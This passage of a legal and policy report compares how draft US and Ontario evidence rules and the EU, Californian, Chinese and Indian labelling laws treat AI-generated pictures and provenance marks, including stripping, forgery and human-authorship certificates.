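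### Where the federal drafts stand

Furman's committee decided in May 2026 that Rule 901 didn't need amending for now, because few courts had dealt with deepfakes. It kept working on 901(c) to have a text ready if that changed. Supporters of a new rule think Rule 901 is too weak for the technology. Delfino (2025), a law professor who proposed her own version, argued that testimony and metadata checks may miss AI manipulation. *Deepfakes in Court* argues instead that judges who understand deepfakes can manage these disputes under the existing rules.

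The case for waiting is reasonable, but the survey gives it little support, because evidence drawn only from fakes that people noticed will always make a rule for unnoticed fakes look unnecessary. But Rule 901(c) applies only once someone suspects a fake, so its main benefit would be to stop a judge from admitting a suspected fake on one witness's word.

Proposed Rule 707 covers evidence that is known to come from a machine. When an expert uses AI to reach a conclusion, Rule 702 already requires the judge to check that the method is reliable. A party might avoid that check by offering the AI output through someone who only ran the program. Under Rule 707, the output would have to meet the same standard as an expert's opinion.

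In a dispute about origin, one side may want to show the jury a score from an AI-image detector. Even the best detector that Hashmi and colleagues tested was often wrong about images from recent generators. Rule 707 would require the insurer to show that the detector was reliable for this kind of picture, ordinarily through an expert.

The committee published proposed Rule 707 for comment in August 2025. It received more than 70 written comments, according to Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking on AI Hits Pause*. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that courts were already receiving AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Others saw no problem yet, and most commenters thought the original term, "machine-generated", was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market advocacy group, argued in its *In re Proposed Rule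 of Evidence 707* (2026) that the text would let in more unreliable testimony.

In May the committee redrafted the rule to cover only AI, require advance notice and require an expert except in unusual circumstances. The expert requirement addresses part of the foundation's objection, since a party would gain little by offering machine evidence instead of an expert. But the committee didn't send the new version out for comment.

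It discussed both drafts again with technologists and lawyers in Boston on October 15, 2026. Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, told the meeting that she didn't expect any future scientific method to detect AI images. Brinsa notes that Anderson and a Meta manager on the same panel both work on provenance marks, the obvious alternative to detection. The detector results are nonetheless consistent with Anderson's prediction.

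Neither draft is close to becoming law. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are edging towards shelving the project, amid worries about burdens on litigators and disagreement over how to define AI. Even if the committee went ahead, the drafts would need public comment and then approval from the judiciary's Standing Committee, the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court, and Congress could then still block them.

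### When a missing record counts against someone

Courts sometimes infer that a missing record would have hurt the party who should have kept it, which is called an adverse inference. It resembles the unraveling argument, in which buyers assume the worst of a silent seller, but it applies only to a party who had a duty to preserve the record.

In federal civil cases, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure further limits the inference that missing electronic data was unfavourable to the party that lost it. The rule applies only to data that the party should have preserved for the lawsuit, that was lost because the party didn't take reasonable steps to preserve it, and that can't be replaced. Even then, the judge can tell jurors to presume that the data was unfavourable only if the party intended to deprive the other side of it.

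Suppose the insurer disputes the station's flood claim, and the station's security system then overwrites the footage from the night of the flood. If a manager forgot to turn off automatic deletion, the judge can try to repair the harm, for example by letting the insurer tell the jury about the loss. If the manager let the system delete the footage to keep it from the insurer, the judge can instruct the jury to presume that it would have helped the insurer, or even dismiss the owner's case. Before 2015, some federal courts let juries infer that lost evidence would have helped the other side even when the loss was merely negligent. The rule-makers ended that partly because companies were spending heavily to preserve everything.

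In his August 2026 essay, Katz applies similar reasoning to provenance records. He argues that a missing C2PA manifest matters only where the facts suggest one should exist. In that case, an unexplained absence raises a question about the party who could have signed the file but didn't.

A missing camera record is stronger evidence that a picture is fake when genuine pictures usually have one. To use invented numbers, suppose a judge starts with a 10% suspicion that a picture is fake, and that 95% of fakes lack a valid camera record. If 80% of genuine pictures also lack one, as might be true of copies from social media, the missing record raises the suspicion only to 12%. If the picture supposedly came straight from a phone that signs every picture it takes, and only 2% of genuine pictures from such phones lack a record, the suspicion rises to 84%.

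Katz works for Encypher, a provenance company that would benefit if courts came to expect signed files. His warning against reading too much into a missing record goes against his employer's interest, so it deserves more weight than his prediction that such gaps will matter more as marking laws take effect.

His comparison with lost evidence is also weak, because Rule 37(e) covers information that existed and that a party failed to keep. A photographer who had switched off signing before the flood never had a record to lose, and she may not be a party to the lawsuit. A judge could still let jurors consider the missing record along with the other evidence, but could not punish the owner for it under that rule. A forger could also easily avoid the inference by saying that the picture came from an old phone that doesn't sign images.

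### Ontario's penalty for hiding AI

Ontario is preparing civil rules that would penalise concealment more directly than the American drafts. Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, reports that the province's Civil Rules Committee has submitted the rules to the attorney general after heavy amendment. They were still a draft in early November 2026, and a revised text was expected that month.

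If a party discloses that AI produced evidence, the judge may ask which system it used, what data and prompts went in, and what shows that the result is reliable. If a court finds that a party offered AI-generated material without disclosing that AI produced it, the court presumes the material inadmissible.

Suppose the station's owner used generative AI to fill in part of a photograph that was too dark to read. Under the American draft, the question would be whether the picture is more likely than not authentic, and hiding the edit would matter mainly as a reason to distrust her. In Ontario, hiding the edit could trigger the presumption against the picture if the court treated the picture as AI-generated. She would do better to disclose the edit and defend it.

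The Ontario committee is more lenient about prompts, since they may reveal a lawyer's strategy. Justice Peter Lauwers, who chairs it, gives the example that asking an AI system to compare a worker's productivity with that of colleagues would produce a materially different answer from asking it to compare the worker's *lack* of productivity. Under the draft, a party could keep its prompts private, but the judge could then refuse the evidence as unreliable, even if the party had admitted using AI.

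The presumption against undisclosed material applies only after a court finds that AI made it, so courts don't start out suspicious of unmarked evidence. The presumption's deterrent effect therefore depends on the chance of discovery. Exclusion also hurts an honest user of AI more than a forger. The station's owner would lose a picture she could have had admitted, while someone who invented the whole flood would lose only an exhibit that no court should have accepted.

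## What do the labelling laws in force presume, and whom do they punish?

The main labelling laws in force, in the EU, California, China and India, all require somebody to mark AI content, but none requires people to treat an unmarked picture as AI-made. None goes as far as Ontario's draft, which would presume undisclosed AI evidence inadmissible. They rely instead on penalties, which fall mainly on the companies that make AI systems or host their output. Only China directly forbids ordinary people to remove or forge a mark.

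Companies are the obvious target because they are easy to catch. A regulator can make a picture with a provider's system, check it for a mark, upload it to a platform and check again, which is roughly what The Washington Post did with its Sora video. Finding out who stripped the mark from one picture among billions is much harder. The penalty needed to deter someone rises as the chance of being caught falls, so a modest fine can be enough for a company, while an anonymous uploader might ignore a very large one.

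### Who has to mark content in the EU

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act divides duties between providers and deployers. Providers must make their systems mark audio, images, video and text in a form that software can read, and must give people a way to detect the marks. This duty took effect on August 2, 2026 for new systems and on December 2 for systems already on the market.

Deployers must put a visible label on deepfakes and on AI text that informs the public about matters of public interest. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, deployers can't rely on the provider's hidden mark, because people must be able to notice the disclosure without special tools. Text needs no label if someone with relevant knowledge has reviewed its substance, not just its spelling, and a person or organisation takes legal responsibility for publishing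 it.

People who use AI for purely personal purposes have no labelling duty, even when they publish the result. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, give the example of individuals who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and share them on social media. The draft guidelines were stricter, and Garina (2026) wrote in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that under them an individual might have to label a publicly shared deepfake about a matter of public interest.

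Under the final text, a news site that generates a fake picture of the flooded station has to label it, but someone who generates and posts the same picture for fun doesn't, however many people see it. A person who regularly earns money from such posts also counts as a professional, so the exemption shouldn't cover people who make fake disaster scenes for advertising income. But it does cover many people who have political motives or enjoy hoaxes, and a regulator may not be able to tell whether the person behind an anonymous account is a professional.

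The prompter who sells unedited AI images as prints runs a business, but he may not have to label them either. A deepfake must resemble something that exists or plausibly could, and must falsely appear authentic or truthful. A picture of an imaginary harbour in the style of an oil painting probably doesn't meet that test, since nobody would take it for a record of a real event. If he calls it hand-painted, he may break consumer law, but Article 50 doesn't seem to cover the sale.

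### What a missing mark means in the EU

Article 50 presumes nothing about unmarked content, and its exceptions are so wide that presuming such content is human-made would often be wrong. Nobody has to mark images, audio or video generated before August 2, 2026. Providers don't have to mark source code, or the results of standard editing such as noise removal and minor colour correction. They may also leave strictly technical output unmarked if safeguards keep it inside a company.

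Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026) reports that the final Guidelines added AI translations to the exempt list. Summaries and substantive rewrites still need a mark. Claude's text watermark appears in translations, though the law doesn't require it. Because of the exemption, a reader who finds no mark in another translation learns very little about whether AI produced it.

A developer who releases a complete AI system under an open licence must still ensure that its output is marked. This duty does not apply to someone who publishes only a model or another component that others must build into a system, though the European Commission encourages marking there too.

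Even where a mark exists, most viewers won't see it. The Act requires providers to inform people no later than their first exposure to the content, but for hidden marks the Guidelines interpret first exposure as the moment someone opens the detection tool to check a file. A provider can therefore meet its duty without any ordinary viewer learning that a picture is AI-made. Visible labels depend on the deployer, and personal posts often don't have one.

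Anyone affected by a missing mark can still complain to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, and the authority can ask for information about the provider's marking methods. But it first has to know which system made the picture, and the mark would have been the easiest way to find out.

### Who answers for stripping and forgery in the EU

The Act requires providers' marks to withstand both common alterations and deliberate attacks, as far as this is technically feasible. Under the Guidelines, feasibility depends on the technology currently on the market rather than on what an individual provider can manage, and providers may take the cost of marking into account. A provider doesn't have to use a method that exists only in a laboratory. If someone defeats a mark that met the state of the art at the time, the provider has probably still complied.

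The Act has no equivalent duty for the person who removes the mark. The Code of Practice is meant to fill this gap through providers' contracts with their users. Slaughter and May (2026) reports that providers who sign the Code must ban removal and tampering in their acceptable use policies, though the Code doesn't make them responsible for what third parties do. PLMJ, another law firm, describes the same ban as a recommendation. On either reading, the ban binds users only because they accepted the provider's terms.

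A provider's terms bind only the people who accepted them. If the prompter removes the watermark from his own image and the provider finds out, it can close his account. If a stranger copies the image from the prompter's website and removes the watermark, the stranger has accepted no terms and the provider has no account to close. The mark won't identify whoever removed it either. The Guidelines say that marking should concern how content was made, not who made it, and that providers shouldn't process information about the creator for this purpose. This protects people who remove marks as well as dissidents and whistleblowers.

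Hosting platforms mostly fall outside Article 50 as well, because a company that merely distributes other people's AI content isn't a deployer. Under the Guidelines, such companies are only "strongly encouraged to preserve the marking", so a platform that discards metadata from every upload doesn't breach Article 50.

The EU's Digital Services Act, a separate law, might hold the largest platforms responsible. It requires very large platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, including disinformation. The Commission points out that AI marks can help with this, so discarding them could count as a failure to reduce a risk. Slaughter and May considers it unsettled who would be liable if a bad actor removed a robust mark from a deepfake and spread the fake widely. The Commission could pursue a platform that ignored such fakes, but it would have to show that the platform's whole approach to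 the risk was inadequate, which takes far more work than showing that a file lost its metadata.

Article 50 also does not ban false marks. If the official responsible for the station's flood defences pastes an AI label onto the real photograph, he is neither a provider nor a deployer, because he hasn't used an AI system. The nearest rule requires providers to mark their output in a way that reliably distinguishes it from other content. A company whose watermark is easy to copy onto photographs might break that rule, but the person who copied it would not. The photographer would have to turn to other law, such as defamation.

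### European fines and the Code of Practice

A large company that breaks Article 50 faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. For small and medium-sized firms the limit is whichever figure is lower, so a design studio with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, notes that slightly larger firms, which the EU calls small mid-caps, also get the lower limit for marking failures.

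On the day the grace period ended, the EU also began to ban AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The maximum fine for breaking that ban is €35 million or 7% of turnover, more than twice the maximum for a missing mark. Legislators evidently consider some content worse than any concealment of its origin. A label doesn't make such content lawful, and under the Guidelines, regulators should disregard labels when deciding whether a picture is illegal.

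Signing the Code makes it easier to show compliance. The European Commission (2026) lists the signatories, who can sign the section for providers, the section for deployers, or both. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026. The total had reached 266 by November 18, with 103 signing the provider section and 219 the deployer section, so 56 had signed both. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI are among the providers.

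Adobe and Midjourney were not on the November list of signatories. Adobe co-founded the C2PA standard, so a missing signature doesn't reliably show whether a company marks its output. Midjourney's absence may matter more, because it embedded no C2PA manifest as of August. Article 50 binds both companies just as it binds the signatories.

Providers who sign generally have to use both signed metadata and a hidden watermark, because no single technique meets all the Act's requirements. Plain text that can't carry metadata needs only one kind of mark. By February 2, 2027, signatories must also make watermark detection work across companies' systems. That deadline matters for platforms because several missed AI images in Indicator's audit by checking only for some companies' signals.

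Faegre Drinker stresses that signing the Code isn't a safe harbour, since regulators can still investigate whether a company does what it promised. Companies that don't sign will probably have to explain more, because the Commission expects them to compare their own methods with the Code's and warns that regulators may ask them for information more often. Regulators may also lower a fine for good conduct under the Code. The Code thus works as a mild penalty default. Staying outside it is lawful, but puts the work of explaining on the company, which knows most about its own system.

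### California

The California AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day as Article 50. Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025) explains that an amendment, AB 853, moved the date from January 1 to August 2, 2026, and added duties for large platforms. In a statement in the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), the chairs of the Code's working group on marking said the two sets of rules were aligned.

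The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) covers images, video and audio, but not text, from AI systems with more than a million monthly users or visitors. Each provider must embed a hidden disclosure in this output and offer a free tool that detects it. Providers must also let users add a visible label, but users don't have to add one. It is therefore normal in California for an AI-generated picture to have no visible label.

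Under the Act, a provider that licenses its system to business customers must also require them by contract to keep the marking function working. If the provider learns that a customer has disabled the function, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. These rules cover a company that turns off marking for everything it produces, but an individual who removes the mark from a single file does not violate the Act.

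National Law Review's *California's Ongoing AI Regulation* (2026) lists further duties that take effect over the next two years for AI providers, large online platforms, sites that host AI systems, and makers of devices that record images or sound.

| Date | Who has a duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| August 2, 2026 | AI providers with over a million monthly users | Embed hidden disclosures and offer a free detection tool |
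| January 1, 2027 | Large online platforms | Detect standard provenance data, show users that it exists, and not knowingly strip it |
| January 1, 2027 | Sites that host AI systems | Not knowingly offer systems that fail to include the disclosures |
| January 1, 2028 | Makers of cameras, phones and recorders | Embed provenance data by default in new devices, with an option to turn it off |

California's law differs most from the EU's in the duty it places on platforms. From January, a social network that discards the metadata from a signed photograph could face a penalty in California, while the EU only encourages it to keep the metadata. The California rule protects only data that follows a widely adopted standard, and only against knowing removal, but a platform that has deleted metadata from every upload for years would struggle to claim it didn't know.

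The rule for hosting sites addresses a gap in marking that providers can't close themselves. A site that offers open models for download will need to consider whether those models mark their output. The rule won't affect people who already have copies, but it should make models that don't mark their output harder to find.

Katz reports that the state's Attorney General, city attorneys and county counsel can seek $5,000 per violation, with each day counting as a new violation. If courts count only one violation per day, a company that breaks the rule for a year would owe about $1.8 million. That is a heavy penalty for a small AI company but a trivial one for a large platform, which might spend as much on a few engineers. But anyone can test whether a platform strips metadata, so violations are almost certain to be detected, and most large companies would rather not openly break a law in their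 home state.

The Act could still be challenged in court. In June, Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Drives States to Act as Federal Rules Lag* warned of a possible challenge from the Trump administration, which opposes state regulation of AI development. Pillsbury describes a suit by the social network X against another Californian law, AB 2655, which required platforms to remove or label deceptive election content. In August 2025 a federal judge ruled that AB 2655 was barred by Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts. That argument looks weaker against the transparency act, which requires platforms to pass on information that a file already contains, not to judge whether a post is deceptive. Platforms could also object on free-speech grounds to the requirement to display this information. No court is known to have blocked the Act.

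Utah and Washington have passed similar laws, according to Katz, but the United States has no general federal one. Katz expects companies to apply the strictest rules to all their output, since running separate systems for California and Europe would be expensive. If he is right, people in places without such laws, including the UK, will also see marked files, but nobody there will be required to preserve the marks.

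### China's three grades of label

China's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* took effect on September 1, 2025. Katz calls the Chinese regime the most prescriptive outside the EU and the United States. AI services must add a visible or audible label to many kinds of output and hidden metadata to the file. A mandatory national standard sets details such as the minimum height of label text on an image, which is 5% of the image's shorter side. Like India's newer rules, the Chinese regime also requires platforms to label some content that arrives without any mark.

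Article 6 requires platforms to check the metadata of files that users upload, and what they must tell viewers depends on what they find.

| What the platform finds | What it must tell viewers |
|---|---|
| Metadata that identifies the content as AI-generated | The content is AI-generated |
| No such metadata, but the user declares that AI made it | The content is possibly AI-generated |
| No metadata and no declaration, but a visible AI label or other traces of AI | The content is suspected to be AI-generated |

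A picture whose metadata has been deleted therefore still gets the "suspected" label if the platform's software finds traces of AI. An unmarked picture without such traces gets no label, so the rule doesn't presume that unmarked content is AI-made. In practice, though, it shifts the burden to painters whose pictures the software flags, because they have to complain.

How often this happens depends on the detector. Suppose 1,000 pictures arrive with no metadata and no declaration, and AI made 200 of them. Assume the platform's detector is right 76% of the time on AI and human pictures alike, the accuracy of the best detector that Hashmi and colleagues tested on recent generators. It will flag 152 AI pictures and 192 human ones, so more than half of the "suspected" labels will be wrong. A platform can set its detector to flag only the clearest cases, but it will then miss more AI pictures.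 "Suspected" accurately describes such odds, but viewers may not read it that way, since people in the labelling experiments often took labels to mean more than they did.

The grading also means that a user who declares AI use in a file that has accidentally lost its metadata is certain to get the label "possibly". A user who says nothing about such a file may get no label, even though the measures require users to declare AI content when they post it.

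Article 10 forbids any organisation or person to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide the required labels, or to supply tools or services for doing so. A Chinese company that sold software for removing Sora's watermark would break this rule even if it never altered a video itself. In the EU, only a provider's own terms would prohibit this.

Article 9 allows a user to ask an AI service for a file without the visible label. The service may agree if its user agreement explains that the user is then responsible for labelling, and it must keep a record of who received the file for at least six months. An advertising agency can therefore get a picture without the visible label, but the authorities can find out who received it. The EU's Guidelines take nearly the opposite approach, since they tell providers not to process information about the creator.

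The measures set no fines and leave punishment to existing laws and regulations, so the likely penalty for a given act is hard to state. For most users the main threat is losing their account. That threat is stronger in China than it would be elsewhere, because platforms must verify the identity of people who post. A person can't easily start again under another name. China has not extended the marking duty to cameras, so someone who takes a photograph has no signed record to show if a platform suspects it is AI-generated.

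### India's pressure on platforms

India amended its rules for online intermediaries in February 2026, effective February 20. The amendments cover "synthetically generated information", which means audio or visual content that software has made or altered so that it appears real and people are likely to mistake it for an actual person or event. The definition excludes routine editing and plain text. Like the EU's definition of a deepfake, it probably also excludes the prompter's painted harbour.

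A service that lets people make such content must label it prominently and embed permanent metadata with a unique identifier, as far as this is technically feasible. It must not let users remove or suppress either. The government dropped an earlier draft's requirement that the label cover at least 10% of the picture.

In India, platforms with more than five million registered users must also ask users whether a post is synthetic before publishing it, check the answer with technical tools, and label the post if the answer or the check shows that it is. Platforms therefore ask about an unmarked post instead of inferring its origin from the missing mark. As in China, users who answer "no" face only a check by the platform's software, but the Indian rules have no separate label for content that the software merely suspects is synthetic.

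Section 79 of India's Information Technology Act normally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, as long as they exercise due diligence. Under the rules, a platform that knowingly allows unlabelled synthetic content, or fails to act on it, has failed in that duty and loses the protection. The amendment also cut the time to obey an official removal order from 36 hours to three.

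Losing this protection matters to a platform only if somebody has a claim over the post. A woman whose face appears in a sexual deepfake has a claim, and a bank whose manager is faked in a fraudulent video might have one too. Nobody has much of a claim over an unlabelled AI picture of a flooded station, although it could mislead thousands of people. The sanction is therefore severe when a post harms identifiable people, but close to nothing when it deceives the public in general. It also gives platforms a reason to remove a doubtful post rather than label it, since a removed post can't lead to a claim.

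Users who lie face account suspension and the general criminal law on fraud and impersonation. The rules don't otherwise punish someone for removing a mark or adding a false one. They make the service whose tool made the content responsible for the mark. That service can stop its own users from switching off the label, but it can't control what they do with the file in another program.

### Why U.S. copyright law gives AI marks little protection

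The United States has had a law against removing certain marks since 1998, but it does little for AI marks. The law, 17 U.S.C. 1202, protects "copyright management information", such as a work's title, the names of its author and owner, and the terms for using it. The owner can claim between $2,500 and $25,000 for each violation without proving any loss. These sums are large compared with California's, and both individuals and companies can have to pay them.

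The protected information doesn't obviously include the fact that AI made something. The statute's list covers a photographer's name in a C2PA record, but not the field for whether a file came from a camera or an AI model. A court might read the list broadly enough to include that field, because the list also covers identifying numbers that refer to the listed information, but the whole list is about who owns a work and who may use it.

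A plaintiff must also show that the defendant removed the information intentionally and knew, or had reasonable grounds to know, that the removal would help or hide copyright infringement. In *Stevens v. CoreLogic* (2018), real estate photographers sued a software company whose programs had stripped the metadata from their pictures. A federal appeals court ruled against them because they had no evidence that the missing metadata would lead to infringement. Most platforms that discard provenance data could raise the same defence, since they do it to save space or protect users' privacy.

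An unedited AI image usually has no copyright in the United States, so removing its mark can't help anyone infringe it. The retoucher's prints contain some protected human work, but Section 1202 forbids removal without the copyright owner's authority, and the owner herself has the most to gain from removing the AI mark. The law was written to protect owners from other people, so it doesn't protect the public from an owner who removes the mark.

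Section 1202's ban on false copyright management information has the same limits, because it applies only to someone who knowingly supplies such information and intends to help or hide infringement. The prompter who signs an AI image with his own name gives false information about the author, but if he copied nobody's work, he has no infringement to hide. The official who marks the genuine station photograph as AI-made wants to discredit it, which isn't infringement either. Section 1202 helps the photographer most when someone deletes her name from the picture in order to sell it.

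Some senators introduced the COPIED Act in 2024 and again in 2025 to fill this gap. It would forbid people to tamper with provenance information in connection with deceptive or unfair commercial practices, even if the content isn't copyrighted. Congress hasn't passed it.

### Enforcement so far

Only China has reported large-scale enforcement. In February 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, said it had taken action against more than 13,000 accounts and removed over 540,000 posts in a campaign against unlabelled AI content. A campaign against the misuse of AI in spring 2025 dealt with more than 3,500 AI products and about 960,000 posts, but it covered many offences besides missing labels.

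These numbers show that Chinese platforms remove a lot when the regulator asks them to. They don't show what share of unlabelled AI posts the platforms found, so they can't establish the chance of being caught. Creators who know that enforcement comes in campaigns can also wait for a campaign to end.

No fine under Article 50 or the California Act appears to have become public by early December 2026. The European marking duty had applied to older systems, which include most of the well-known ones, for only a few days. Regulators will probably begin with letters and requests for information. They can act on their own initiative or on complaints, but a viewer who doesn't know that a picture is AI-made has no reason to complain about a missing label. British hallmarking officers have the same difficulty with buyers who don't know they've been cheated.

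The duties on providers should be the easiest to enforce, since regulators can test the systems directly. A case over a removed mark would be harder, because the regulator would have to decide whether the mark was as strong as the state of the art allowed, and experts disagree about what the state of the art is.

The regimes compare as follows.

| | EU | California | China | India | 17 U.S.C. 1202 |
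|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must mark | Providers mark output. Professional deployers label deepfakes and some text. | Providers with over a million monthly users. Device makers from 2028. | AI services, platforms, and users who post AI content | AI services and large platforms. Users must declare. | Nobody |
| What follows from a missing mark | No presumption. A regulator may question the provider. | No presumption | A "suspected" label if the platform finds traces of AI | The platform asks the user and checks the answer | Nothing |
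| Who answers for stripping | Providers, if their marks are too weak. Users only under terms of use. | Large platforms from 2027. Business customers can lose their licence. | Anyone who does it maliciously, and suppliers of tools for it | Services that let users remove marks | Anyone who removes owner information and should know this aids infringement |
| Who answers for forgery | Nobody under Article 50 | Nobody under the Act | Anyone who does it maliciously | Mostly general criminal law | Anyone who gives false owner information to aid infringement |
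| Penalty | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | $5,000 a violation, counted daily | Set by other laws. Often removal or loss of an account. | Loss of protection from liability for users' posts | $2,500 to $25,000 a violation |
| Enforcement so far | No public fine known | No public penalty known | Campaigns against thousands of accounts | No public case known | Private lawsuits, mostly unrelated to AI marks |

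## Could unmarked work be treated as unverified by default?

No labelling law in force directs people to doubt an unmarked picture. Some people want to make doubt the default by having cameras, publishers and authors mark what is genuine. Anything unmarked would then count as unconfirmed, though not necessarily as AI-made.

At the end of 2025, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, posted a 20-page presentation on the "new era of infinite synthetic content". He thinks users must adapt to a new default assumption, that not everything they see is real (Jacobs, *Instagram CEO says in the age of AI*). He expects it to become "more practical to fingerprint real media than fake media" (Engadget, *Instagram chief*).

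The best argument for his plan is that marking genuine content requires cooperation only from people who want others to believe them, and they have a reason to keep the mark in place, as a silversmith does. Marking AI content works only if every generator applies the mark, including models that people run at home. But the plan would also suit Instagram, which did worst in Indicator's March audit, because it would shift much of the work to camera makers and creators.

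Mosseri also advised creators to favour "unflattering" images as a sign that they are real. That can't work for long, since anyone can ask an image generator for a badly lit photograph.

### Signing pictures at capture or publication

Some of the equipment for marking work already exists. The Reuters Institute lists Canon, Sony and Leica among the camera makers that use Content Credentials, and Google's recent Pixel phones automatically attach them to every photograph. California will require something similar of new devices from 2028. News organisations such as the BBC can sign work later, when they publish it.

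If a Pixel signs a picture of a flooded station, the record shows that a camera captured the image. If the BBC signs a passenger's video of the same flood, the record shows that the BBC published it, and viewers rely on whatever checks its journalists made. The BBC's signature is more useful to a passenger whose phone is too old to sign the video, but it also gives large newsrooms more say over which witnesses are believed.

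Relying on signatures makes each failure of the signing system more harmful. When Nikon revoked its camera certificates in 2025, few people noticed because hardly anyone was checking them. If platforms had been treating unsigned pictures as unverified, every honest customer's signed work would have lost its verified status in one day.

### Certificates for human writing

Books have no equivalent of a signing camera, so authors' organisations have started issuing certificates. The largest programme is Human Authored, run by the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation. The Guild opened it to members in January 2025 and, in March 2026, to anyone whose book is published in the United States. Members pay nothing and others pay $10 a title. By March 2026, more than 3,000 authors had certified 5,000 titles, according to Publishers Weekly's *Authors Guild Opens Human Authored Certification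 to All U.S. Authors and Publishers* (2026).

The Society of Authors launched a British version the same month. After six months it had over 1,400 authors and more than 2,000 books (Dillon, 2026, *Human Authored*). The Writers' Union of Canada followed in late November. Its scheme had close to a hundred authors by the next morning, according to *What “Human Authored” Means… to Humans* (The Book (and Bird) Room, 2026), a blog by John Degen, who worked on the launch.

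All three certify only the text. The American rules allow a very small amount of AI text, such as spell-checker corrections, and use the U.S. Copyright Office's threshold for this. An author can't use AI to rewrite whole sentences. The mark doesn't apply to a book's cover, but the Guild considers printing it on AI-generated cover art to be against the spirit of the programme.

The three organisations use the same name for their certification, but their rules differ slightly. The Guild's original terms allowed AI for brainstorming and outlining. Some authors objected, and the Guild responded with *Clarifications Regarding the Human Authored Certification Terms*. The Authors Guild's *Human Authored FAQ* now accepts such use "only at a very high level" and treats developing characters and plot with AI as outside the spirit of the mark. The Writers' Union of Canada's *Frequently Asked Questions*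 still lists brainstorming and outlining as acceptable. Wiggin's *AI and Copyright*, a law firm's summary of the British scheme, also lists brainstorming among the permitted uses. A novelist who gets her plot from a chatbot but writes every sentence herself could therefore probably certify the book with the Canadian union but not with the Guild.

Several private schemes compete with these. Some take the author's word and others look for evidence.

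| Scheme | What it certifies | What stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Human Authored (U.S., UK, Canada) | A person wrote the text, apart from minor help from software | The author's signed declaration. The Guild also verifies identity. |
| Not By AI | People made at least 90% of the content | The user's own word |
| The Authenticity Initiative | The author doesn't use AI-generated content | A pledge, and a look at the author's social media and book listings |
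| Verify My Writing | The text scores at least 95 out of 100 for human writing | One AI detector, Pangram |
| ProudlyHuman | No more than minimal AI use, in text, art, music and other work | A declaration and an identity check. For text, also several detectors, with a human reviewer for unclear cases. |
| Books By People | A person conceived and wrote the book, using AI at most for spelling or formatting | A review of how the author wrote it, including the manuscript's history |

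The audits differ considerably in depth. Books By People's *Defending Organic Literature in an AI World* describes a short review of creation accounts, manuscript history and "signature analysis", under regulations approved by the UK's Intellectual Property Office. Books By People sells membership to publishers and, according to Rare Book Monthly, reviews their editorial practices and checks samples of their titles, so the certificate depends partly on trust in the publisher.

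Auditing has been hard to sustain. Writer Beware's *Dear Author, Are You Human?* describes Authortegrity, a service that combined AI detectors with identity checks, early drafts and vouching by peers. The service planned to make the process too tedious for someone churning out AI books but easy enough for a real author, so that completing it would be a credible signal of human authorship. It would have counted a book as human-authored if a person had written half of it. The app opened in October 2024, and by January 2026 it was on hold until further notice.

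### How much is a promise worth?

In *My Concerns About the Authors Guild Human Authored Certification*, the industry commentator Jane Friedman objects that the Guild takes authors at their word. She calls certification without independent verification "not meaningful". Writer Beware considers it deceptive, because readers who see a seal will assume that somebody checked.

Mary Rasenberger, who heads the Guild, replied to Friedman that no detector is accurate enough for the Guild's purposes and that contracts are a normal way to enforce a promise. Every author who signs a book deal already guarantees that the work is original, and publishers don't investigate that either. A false certificate is a breach of contract, a trademark infringement, and probably consumer fraud. She thinks few authors would risk liability of hundreds of thousands of dollars for a seal.

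The threat of liability is weaker than that sum suggests. Suppose the seal adds $500 to what a book earns and the liability is $200,000. An author who weighs only the money will be deterred only if the chance of having to pay is above one in 400. Rasenberger says any lawsuit would cost six figures or more and that the Guild has no litigation fund. The Guild would also have to prove that a machine wrote the text, though it says no reliable test exists.

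Readers do sometimes detect AI use, as in 2025, when they found AI prompts left in several self-published romance novels. But careful cheats don't leave prompts behind, and for most books the realistic sanctions are a warning letter, removal from Amazon and embarrassment. The licence also lets the Guild make an author tell distributors and customers that a book didn't qualify, which costs the Guild almost nothing and might frighten a professional novelist more than a lawsuit.

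The Guild's precautions are better suited to stopping mass fraud. It verifies identities, limits each author to ten titles a year without special permission, and gives every title its own number in a public database. A scammer with 300 AI books can't certify them all under one name. Any reader can catch a logo copied onto an unregistered book by searching for the title, much as a buyer in India can look up a gold ring.

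Friedman worries more about ordinary authors than about scammers. After talking to small presses that run manuscripts through Pangram, she suspects that the share of books with AI-generated or AI-assisted text is approaching 25 to 50 per cent, particularly in nonfiction. Some of those authors would sign the declaration sincerely. A commenter on her article describes a manuscript that has been in progress for years, and wonders whether the first editor used AI and whether anyone remembers what a chatbot changed in the third draft. The Guild holds authors liable for AI text they knew about, so a certificate can be false without anyone having broken the contract.

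Degen doesn't claim that the mark proves anything. He has declared his own crime novel human-authored and describes the declaration as a promise to the reader. His position is consistent, but a reader who doesn't know him has little reason to doubt an unmarked book because of that promise.

### Forged certificates and sabotaged pictures

As with any mark that buyers want, the temptation with a human-made certificate is to fake it.

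Forgers can test their text against a detector before seeking a seal that relies on it. Alexios Mantzarlis, a co-founder of Indicator, found that rhyme, repetition and archaic language all helped AI text get past the detector Pangram. He then built 588 AI samples around these weaknesses, and Pangram passed 86% of them as human. That figure shows what a determined forger can do rather than the tool's usual error rate, and Mantzarlis thinks Pangram is probably reliable on large collections of text.

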